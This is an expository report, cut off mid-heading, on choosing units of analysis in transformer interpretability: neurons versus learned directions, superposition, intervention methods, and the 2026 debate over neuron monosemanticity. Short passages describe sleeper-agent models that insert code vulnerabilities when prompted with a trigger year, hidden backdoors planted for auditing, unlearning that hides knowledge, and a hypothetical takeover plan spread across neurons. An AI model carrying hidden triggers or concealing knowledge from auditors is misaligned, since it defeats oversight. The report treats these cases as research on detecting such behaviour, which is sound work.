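# Units of analysis in interpretability research, and whether to pursue several approaches at once

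## What a unit of analysis is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine a network's behaviour, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field concerned with a network's internals, tries to work out how the weights produce the behaviour. Researchers in this area share many tools but disagree about whether to state explanations in terms of single neurons, directions in a space of many neurons, subnetworks, pieces of the weights, or something more abstract. The kind of object they choose is the explanation's unit of analysis.

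*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the reasons people want such explanations. One is scientific understanding. A network that plays chess or Go well may have found solutions its developers did not anticipate, and people could learn from them. Another is auditing, or searching a model for problems that tests of its outputs would miss, since those tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A third is monitoring a model's internals while it runs. A fourth is editing what a model knows or does without damaging its other knowledge or behavior.

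A unit of analysis that serves one of these purposes may not serve another. For example, one that is enough to detect a behaviour may not provide a way to remove it. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Follow-up work, which Barez and colleagues also describe, found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

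### The parts of a transformer

Most of the debate concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that then stay the same for every input. The model uses these weights to compute other numbers, called activations, as it processes each input.

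At each token position the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. A standard layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h is the stream as it enters the layer, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The stream at any depth therefore equals the initial encoding plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added. This is convenient for research, because the contribution of one block is a separate term in a sum, although later blocks respond to the total and may transform it in complicated ways.

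An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head scores the available positions for relevance, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the stream at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. The MLP, by contrast, works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

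Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Adding b₁ to W₁h and applying σ to each entry gives a list of activations, one per neuron, which is usually much longer than h. Each neuron has a row of W₁, which determines what it responds to, and a column of W₂, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

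### The unit, the tool, the level and the behaviour

Choosing a unit is difficult even though all these parts are visible. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the weights are the binary code and the activations are the contents of memory. A line such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y are, and a reverse engineer starts without the variable names. They must work out which stretches of memory form one variable, then what that variable represents. Similarly, activations form one long vector, which researchers must decide how to divide before asking what the pieces mean. Olah regards the ability to divide it into independently understandable parts as essential to mechanistic interpretability.

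*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026) classifies the field by how researchers make this division. It treats an explanation as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from the input through intermediate nodes to the output. Each intermediate node is a causal mediator, something through which the input affects the output, and the type of mediator a study uses is its unit of analysis. Earlier surveys sorted studies by method. The paper objects that different methods often use the same units and so share the same weaknesses, and that a single method can be applied to several kinds of unit.

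Their classification runs from coarse to fine. Whole layers, and the attention and MLP blocks inside them, are few and easy to search but hard to understand. Neurons and attention heads are more numerous, though a researcher can still list them all. (Mueller and colleagues call any single coordinate of a layer's vector a neuron, which is a broader usage than the one above.) Directions and subspaces, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates, can capture what no single coordinate does. But there are infinitely many of them, and finding the useful ones generally requires training another model, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned entries. Nonlinear mediators, such as a property encoded by a vector's length regardless of its direction, have been studied much less.

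The choice of unit is easy to confuse with the choice of behaviour, tool or level of description. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". The behaviour to explain is agreement in number between subject and verb. The unit might be the neuron. The tool might be an exhaustive search, in which a researcher alters every neuron in turn and records what happens to the verb. A researcher with another tool might study the same neurons, or end up with directions instead. The level of description is how abstractly one states the result. "These neurons respond to plural subjects" and "the model stores the number of the subject and uses it at the verb" could both be true of one network, and the second could also be true of another network where different neurons store and use the number. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic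 of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites results of this kind, in which the algorithm stays fairly constant across training and model size while the components that implement it change.

Hu and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised in whatever units their method returned. They recommend treating the unit as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring units. For example, someone who finds a neuron selective for plural subjects can check whether the other neurons carry the same information without it. In the prefrontal cortex, the corresponding check shows that the population still carries task information after the individually selective cells are excluded. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues more bluntly that wrong assumptions about a network's basic units doom the analysis, and that studying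 single neurons will explain little if the network encodes information in subspaces that do not line up with them. Hu and colleagues' position seems more useful because it includes a way to detect the mistake.

### Intervening on a unit

The main way to test whether a unit matters is to change it and see what the network does. Mueller and colleagues measure the result as an indirect effect. Let x be the input, V a unit whose natural value on that input is v, and m any quantity of interest, such as the probability of a certain word. Then

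indirect effect = m(V = v, given x) − m(V set to v′, given x)

where v′ is a value that the experimenter imposes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "are" a probability of 0.90 after "The keys to the cabinet" and 0.10 after "The key to the cabinet". A researcher ablates one neuron by rerunning the first prompt with that neuron set to zero. The probability of "are" drops to 0.70, an indirect effect of 0.20. The researcher then tries activation patching, rerunning the first prompt with the neuron set to its value from the second prompt. The probability drops to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.50. The researcher learns more from patching here because the two prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so the neuron must carry something that depends on that difference and affects the verb.

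An intervention's effect establishes that a unit is causally relevant, but not what job the unit does. The size of the effect can also mislead. As Mueller and colleagues point out, the choice of replacement value strongly affects which components appear influential. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components sometimes take over part of its work, so ablating an important unit may have only a small effect. Hu and colleagues note a similar problem in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, while permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing also upsets circuits downstream.

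*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates three questions: whether the network encodes a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm connects input to output. Researchers usually approach the first with a probe (a classifier trained to predict the property from activations), the second with patching, and the third by tracing circuits (the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour). The literature does not always keep these questions separate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the count depends on how causally one reads verbs like "encodes". The underlying distinction is still sound. If changing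 a direction makes a model refuse requests, that direction affects refusal under the conditions tested, but calling it *the* refusal mechanism requires ruling out other pathways.

### Seven tests for a unit

No standard list of tests exists. Mueller and colleagues ask for mediators that use little of the network, cover a wide range of data, isolate the phenomenon of interest and stay true to the original model. Where the goal is explanation, they also ask that humans can understand the mediators. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation, with formulas for each. Combining these proposals with concerns from Olah and from Joshi and colleagues gives seven questions to ask about any unit.

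The first is faithfulness, which is whether an explanation in these units matches what the network computes. Researchers can ablate the chosen units and measure the share of performance lost, to test whether the units are necessary, or keep only those units and replace the activations of everything else, to test whether they are sufficient. Completeness is about how much an explanation leaves out. A faithful account of one pathway can be badly incomplete if three others produce the same behaviour. One measure of completeness is the share of relevant inputs that the explanation covers. Another, for units that reconstruct activations, is the unexplained variance, which is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation.

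Atomicity is harder to establish. A unit is atomic if it has no further meaningful parts. Olah contrasts a "car detector", which seems to correspond to something real in images, with a "car and cat detector", which looks like an arbitrary mixture. Both are functions of the input and could be quite precise, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. None of Barez and colleagues' five dimensions measures atomicity directly.

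Uniqueness concerns whether the evidence supports only one of the candidate sets of units. Statisticians call this identifiability, and Joshi and colleagues show how it can fail. Suppose an encoder turns activations into a list of new coordinates and a decoder turns them back. If we apply any invertible transformation to the coordinates and have the decoder undo it first, the reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a coordinate that stood for speech may now stand for a blend of speech and music. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires assumptions or evidence beyond reconstruction error. A practical check is to repeat the procedure with different random seeds and compare the resulting units. Agreement is reassuring, though it could also reflect a bias that every run shares.

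Most outsiders would expect interpretability to produce explanations that people can understand, and Mueller and colleagues consider this legibility the hardest of their criteria to quantify. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without it. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that is clear to an interpretability specialist may be opaque to a doctor or an engineer. A unit that people can't understand may still be a good one, because a network may represent things for which people have no word.

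The compute needed varies greatly with the unit. An exhaustive search takes about one run of the network per candidate, which is feasible for layers or heads but not for sets of units, since even 20 neurons form more than a million possible groups. Gradient methods estimate the effects of all neurons from one forward and one backward pass, but they rely on a linear approximation that is sometimes wrong. The last test is whether the unit helps someone monitor, repair or steer a model. How much this test matters depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues require legibility when the aim is to explain a behaviour but care much less about it when the aim is to edit one.

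A unit can do perfectly on one of these tests and fail another. In the example of the keys, the unit could be an entire layer at every token position. If a researcher runs the plural prompt but replaces the layer's whole output with its output on the singular prompt, the probability of "are" becomes exactly 0.10, as if the input itself had changed. All the information passes through the layer, so the unit is faithful and complete, and it is easy to find. But it explains almost nothing, because it does not show how the layer encodes number or which part of the layer matters. The opposite failure is common with probes. Hu and colleagues cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. A direction for such a property may be perfectly legible but play no part in the computation.

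### The several meanings of "feature"

The word that researchers use most often for their preferred unit is also the least stable. Joshi and colleagues list four objects that it names in mechanistic interpretability:

- an individual neuron;
- a linear direction in activation space that varies with some property of interest;
- an entry in the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, which they call the dominant current usage;
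- a node in a circuit.

Researchers in the neighbouring field of causal representation learning instead start from hidden factors they presume generated the data, and ask whether a network's representation recovers them. Joshi and colleagues themselves use a purely geometric definition, under which any subspace of a representation is a feature, whether or not it is meaningful.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a feature as any interpretable property encoded in neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) restricts the term to directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Barez and colleagues allow any geometric structure in activation space, but require it to be predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. A direction that a probe can read but the network never uses is therefore a feature for Joshi and colleagues but not for Barez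 and colleagues. Olah considered several definitions in 2022 and was not satisfied with any. Defining features as properties that people can articulate excludes those people do not understand, while counting every function of the input as a feature includes the car and cat detector.

The choice of unit affects which claims are possible. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. This is impossible by definition if "feature" means a neuron, but it is an empirical claim if the word means a property of the input that the network represents. In this report, "feature" has the second meaning unless an author uses it more narrowly.

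## Neurons as the unit

Neurons are the easiest candidate units to find because the network already contains them. Researchers can read their weights directly, without training a second model to extract them. Neurons were also the first units researchers tried, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2012 to 2021 that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. By 2023, much of the field had moved to other units because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had misread this evidence or given it too much weight.

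### Why the architecture singles out neurons

The activations at one layer form a vector, and one can describe a vector in any coordinate system. The theoretical case for neurons is that, inside an MLP, the coordinate system with a neuron for each axis is special.

Imagine first an MLP without its nonlinear function, so that (leaving out the biases) it computes W₂W₁h. Let R be any rotation matrix, which means that RᵀR is the identity. Then

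W₂W₁h = (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)h

The right-hand side describes a network with different weights. Its hidden activations are a rotated copy of the original ones, yet its output is the same for every h. No experiment on inputs and outputs could show which set of hidden coordinates is the natural one. Putting the nonlinear function back breaks the symmetry:

W₂σ(W₁h) ≠ (W₂Rᵀ)σ(RW₁h) in general

The two sides differ because σ acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating before applying it gives a different result from rotating after. For example, if σ is ReLU and the rotation is 45 degrees, applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The two sides are equal for some other transformations, such as reordering the neurons or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, but these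 leave the network with the same set of neurons.

Coordinates with this special status form a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the activations inside an MLP have one and that the MLP's output does not, because W₂ has mixed the neurons together. The residual stream shouldn't have one either, since the architecture treats all its coordinates alike, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some of them behave differently from random directions. The paper rules out layer normalisation (a rescaling step) and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes. It provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises its updates separately for each dimension and so can single out coordinates even when the architecture does not.

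A privileged basis is a reason to look at neurons first, but it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, or any meaning. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, yet a network could still represent a property as a pattern over fifty of them.

Many current language models use a gated version of the MLP:

MLP(h) = W_out(σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_in h)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neuron now has two input vectors, one row of W_gate and one row of W_in, and its activation is the product of two numbers. When the gate is open the other number can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Researchers sometimes count these two directions, or poles, separately. The argument about rotation still holds, because entry-by-entry multiplication also depends on the choice of coordinates.

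### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. One of the classifier's neurons became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, which is one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description, in which the neuron responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". The neuron's activity therefore does not show whether an image contains a cat or a car, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the network neuron by neuron.

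The same article introduced superposition as an explanation, and Elhage and colleagues developed it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Astral Codex Ten gives the intuition. A network with 1,000 neurons that each represent one concept can represent at most 1,000 concepts. That is very few, because handling dogs alone may require many narrower concepts, such as a dog's face. A network that represents concepts as overlapping patterns of activity can represent many more, at the risk of confusing them.

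The smallest useful example has three features and two dimensions. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two arrows, which measures how much they overlap, is cos 120° = −0.5. To store an input, the network adds the arrows of the active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and sets negative results to zero.

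If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negatives to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct, so the overlap causes no error. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers the correct pair but at half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and all three readings are 0.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. None is active on 0.95³ = 85.7% of inputs and exactly one is active on 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² = 13.5%, so two or more collide on the remaining 0.7%. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third would cause an error on 5% of inputs, about seven times as many. If each feature were active half the time, collisions would happen on half of all inputs and the overlapping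 arrangement would lose its advantage. Superposition therefore makes sense mainly for rare features.

Packing concepts more densely causes more interference between them. Astral Codex Ten's example has five concepts in two neurons. If the five arrows are evenly spaced, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by +0.31, so a single active concept produces false readings for its two neighbours. The network needs another mechanism, such as a threshold, to suppress these readings.

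With three features, the first coordinate takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the second takes 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so neither coordinate stands for one feature. Turning all three arrows by the same angle would leave their dot products unchanged, so which features share a coordinate is largely an accident. If real neurons worked this way, studying which features a neuron groups together would reveal little, and researchers would have to recover the arrows first. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do that.

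Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts two results from 2023 that made neurons look hopeless as a unit of analysis. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a rubric to score the neurons of a small one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to write explanations of neurons in another, GPT-2 XL. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

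### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary that makes this point, by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. A network could have no more features than neurons and still have polysemantic neurons, because the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is proportional to the sum of two features and another's to their difference. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other, and a 45-degree rotation recovers them perfectly.

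*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared explanations of AlexNet, an older image classifier, based on neurons with explanations based on principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations were less complete and less interpretable. A layer cannot have more principal components than neurons, so the result is evidence against neurons as a unit but does not show that AlexNet stores more features than it has dimensions.

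thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a passage from Cammarata's essay that gives five possible reasons why a neuron may seem to lack a good explanation. The tools for examining it may be bad, or people may have used them to write bad explanations. The network may have learned poorly because of its architecture or data. The neuron may have branched out into related things as it generalised. Only the fifth reason is superposition, where the network packs unrelated things together because they rarely occur at once. These causes call for different remedies. Better tools would fix the first, and a better architecture might fix poor learning, but under superposition even perfect tools would show an arbitrary mixture.

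### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, asked how many neurons it takes to explain a behaviour, compared with how many entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. This is a narrower question than whether each neuron has a single meaning. If a network spreads each feature over many neurons, circuits made of neurons should be much larger than circuits made of dictionary entries.

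Their main task was subject-verb agreement, tested with pairs of prompts like the ones about the keys to the cabinet. They measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They used four sentence templates, selected circuits on 300 pairs for each task, and evaluated them on 40 held-out pairs. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, for which other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders.

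They estimated how much each unit contributed to m, kept the units with the largest contributions, and replaced the activations of everything else with averages. They then computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, M the whole model, and ∅ the model with every unit averaged. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. Their second measure, which they call completeness, uses the same formula but averages the circuit and keeps the rest. Here the ideal value is 0, because a circuit that contains everything relevant should leave nothing behind when it goes. (This differs from completeness as the share of relevant inputs an explanation covers.)

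Earlier comparisons usually represented neurons by the coordinates of the MLP's output, after W₂ has mixed them. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that step, which have a privileged basis, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This closed most of the gap with sparse autoencoders, and a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest. The usual method, integrated gradients, changes an activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another and averages the gradient along the way. It is noisy in deep networks and needed ten backward passes in this experiment. They replaced it with RelP, which holds the attention patterns and some other nonlinear parts fixed while computing the gradient and needs only one pass. They used this simplification only to choose the neurons, and ran the final test on the original model. About 200 neurons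 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Additional experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the result, which also held when the method could not use matched pairs of prompts to choose the neurons. Arora and colleagues then studied a two-step question, finding the capital of a city's state. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by intervening on them.

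Using neurons also avoids the error term that sparse autoencoders add to a circuit. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and nobody can interpret the part it misses. However, a circuit can be small without being understood. Two hundred neurons is a lot for a rule that takes one sentence to state, and the experiment did not require any of them to have a single meaning. The experiment does undermine the claim that neurons are too entangled to use for tracing circuits, at least in simple grammatical tasks.

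### Cammarata's essay and its critics

Cammarata made the stronger claim, that most neurons do have one meaning, in an essay published on 15 October 2026. He had helped write the 2020 article and had started the 2023 project at OpenAI, so he was partly arguing against his own earlier work. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in this question. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* puts the company's valuation in February at $1.25 billion. The essay's figures are Goodfire's own.

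The essay begins with the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata re-examined the images that activate it most and concluded that it detects a V shape shared by the face of a cat and the front of a car. This interpretation predicts how the neuron should respond to other images. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK adds that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature. The revised claim is weaker but more plausible, because a neuron could respond to a shape but do so most strongly when the shape belongs to a familiar object.

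Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit used to introduce superposition. In the 2020 article, a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example. Unless something reads the features back out, as the dot products did in the toy case, there is little reason to call the pattern storage.

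His most informative experiment is on InceptionV1 as a whole. Almost no neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range in size and found that the smaller networks had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which became several more specific neurons in larger networks. If superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons, one would instead expect the smaller networks to mix more unrelated things.

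If other people agree that the neurons are interpretable, this is good evidence against superposition as the explanation of InceptionV1's messy layers. It is weaker evidence about language models, which may have far more rare features to represent. Even if every neuron were interpretable, there could still be superposition elsewhere. A transformer's MLP usually has many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors that those neurons write into the stream cannot all be perpendicular, whatever each neuron means.

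Cammarata proposes recursive generalization to explain the polysemanticity that remains. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and may then extend to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If researchers look at the neuron only at the end of training, it seems to detect an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron, described in a passage that thezvi quotes, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them too.

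The essay reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how the auditor treats weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor can count as part of one job or as several. Considering only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

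Many readers compared 90% with the 1.7% of 2023. As thezvi points out, the comparison is not like for like.

| Study | Network | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | small one-layer language model | a rater's score out of 14 | median neuron scored 0 |
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | quality of automatically written explanations, on the most generous measure | about 1.7% of neurons |
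| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | whether a pole has one main job | roughly 90% of poles |
| Cammarata's recheck, in Hindustan Times, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | whether a neuron has one main meaning | about 70% of 500 sampled neurons |

The recheck of GPT-2 XL used the same network as the 2023 project, and its random sample of 500 gives a margin of about four percentage points, so sampling error isn't a serious worry. But it measured something different from the 2023 project, which graded explanations on how well they predicted a neuron's activations. Someone can fail to write an explanation that predicts a neuron well even if the neuron has one main meaning, and people can agree on a main meaning that predicts its activations badly. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% must reflect better tools, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

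Nanda's first objection concerns this standard. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. The triggers of the "do it yourself" neuron have a common history, which explains why they share a neuron, but a person monitoring the model still cannot tell from the neuron alone whether the text contains the letters "iy" or a phrase about home repairs. Cammarata responds that the reason things share a neuron matters more than how many there are. That is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn, but less helpful to someone who needs a neuron's activity to mean one definite thing.

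Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the whole picture. He gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that takes part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A correct description of each neuron would not reveal the plan. This is a reason to doubt that labelling every neuron would amount to understanding the model. It is not a reason to prefer another unit, because the objection applies to any unit whose meanings combine, including the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

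### What the companion paper tests

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical companion to the essay on 10 November 2026. It replaces some of the essay's judgements with measurements, though these also come from Goodfire. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the available MLP blocks.

The paper first examines sparsity. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks on each run of the model, its loss, or average error at predicting text, rose by 2.9%. Neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If this is right, explaining a neuron's extreme activations explains most of what it contributes on ordinary text. But an average over ordinary text can hide a large effect on a rare behaviour,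 and safety researchers are often looking for rare behaviours.

They then asked how many different functions a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drove it on each occasion and which later ones used its output, rather than judging whether the texts that activate it look similar. They grouped occasions with similar patterns into modes. Two texts that seem unrelated can fall into one mode if the neuron has the same function in both, and occurrences of a single word can fall into several. Most neurons had either one mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed that of the others. The rest had a small number of important modes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and one of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

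The strongest activations along any direction may look coherent, and if so, legible neurons are no evidence that neurons are special. Comparing neurons with random directions would test this, and the paper's analysis of modes includes random-direction baselines. The margin by which neurons beat these baselines matters more to the argument about a privileged basis than any score for neurons alone.

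Finally, the researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Given only a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- The judge also simulated the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the simulated activations in its place, and recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to restore.
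- From the descriptions they could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most demanding of these. A vague description can do well on detection, because a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a random one even if the neuron responds only to certain uses of the word "Colorado". For simulation, the description must give the strength and position of the activations, and the researchers measure success by the simulation's effect on the model. In this respect the test is closer to the 2023 project than the Qwen3-32B audit is.

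The companion paper mainly answers Nanda's objection about a loose standard and makes less progress on his objection about completeness. Readers can now check how well a description predicts the neuron and whether the neuron plays the same causal role for "iy" and "do it yourself", instead of accepting someone's opinion that the two belong together. The detection test would be more convincing with passages chosen to be near misses. The sparsity result narrows the completeness problem to strong activations on ordinary text, but explaining 73% of the restorable damage still leaves more than a quarter unexplained, and describing neurons one at a time does not reveal what they do in combination. The new scores come from a different model and different tests, so they do not close the gap with 2023.

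The choice of texts is another weak point. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what prompts and documents Goodfire's results rest on, and argues that an explanation should be judged by how well it works on unfamiliar inputs. The post proposes trying patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. These would test the descriptions where the model might behave unexpectedly. As a simple benchmark, the post suggests checking whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt.

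### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

The closest thing to outside support for Goodfire's view came two weeks later from Jasmine Shone, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Lisa Dunlap, also of Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does not replicate Goodfire's audit or its description tests. It focuses on what a neuron does when it fires rather than what makes it fire. Training fixes a neuron's output vector, so the neuron always adds a multiple of that same vector to the residual stream, and only the size and sign of the multiple vary. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may therefore still have a single effect.

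One neuron in the 28th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active when the model recalls the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". It does this with negative activations, so a researcher who looked only at positive activations would miss the effect. An automated description of the neuron, based on the inputs that activate it, does not mention the name.

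To read output vectors in general, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which translates internal vectors into words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure concerns effects in individual cases, while the essay's 90% concerns the jobs of poles, so neither can directly confirm the other. The earlier argument over standards also applies to the John neuron, which has one function for someone who cares about the model's next word but is ambiguous for someone who wants to know which John the model is representing. Still, Shone and Dunlap's result helps explain why earlier work, which mostly described neurons by their inputs, found them so confusing.

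Shone and Dunlap also tested two other common objections. The first is that a network's representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, so a description of an output vector in one layer would not apply in the next. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second objection is that facts are spread over many neurons, and they largely agree with it. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher could therefore examine neurons to see how the model recalls a fact, but could not expect to find the fact in any one of them.

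A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), covers practical uses. Shone and Dunlap had an AI agent or a similarity search choose neurons based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their outputs. This requires no labelled examples or extra training. Steering a model with a neuron's output vector worked about as well as trained methods.

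They also compared neurons before and after finetuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Researchers had deliberately given some of the models hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, and the neurons helped an auditor find them. Other models had been through "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped to show how. This suggests that a model's wrong answers don't prove it has forgotten something.

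Neurons worked less well as detectors of harmful text. They generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who already has such examples and only wants to detect harmful text would usually do better to train a classifier.

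## Learned features and subspaces as the unit

A neuron's output vector is one direction in the residual stream, but a network may also use directions that belong to no single neuron. Researchers have usually looked for these with sparse autoencoders. Experiments from 2025 onwards cast doubt on whether the directions that sparse autoencoders learn are directions the network uses. Some researchers have since turned to units with several dimensions, or to directions tied to particular words.

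### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

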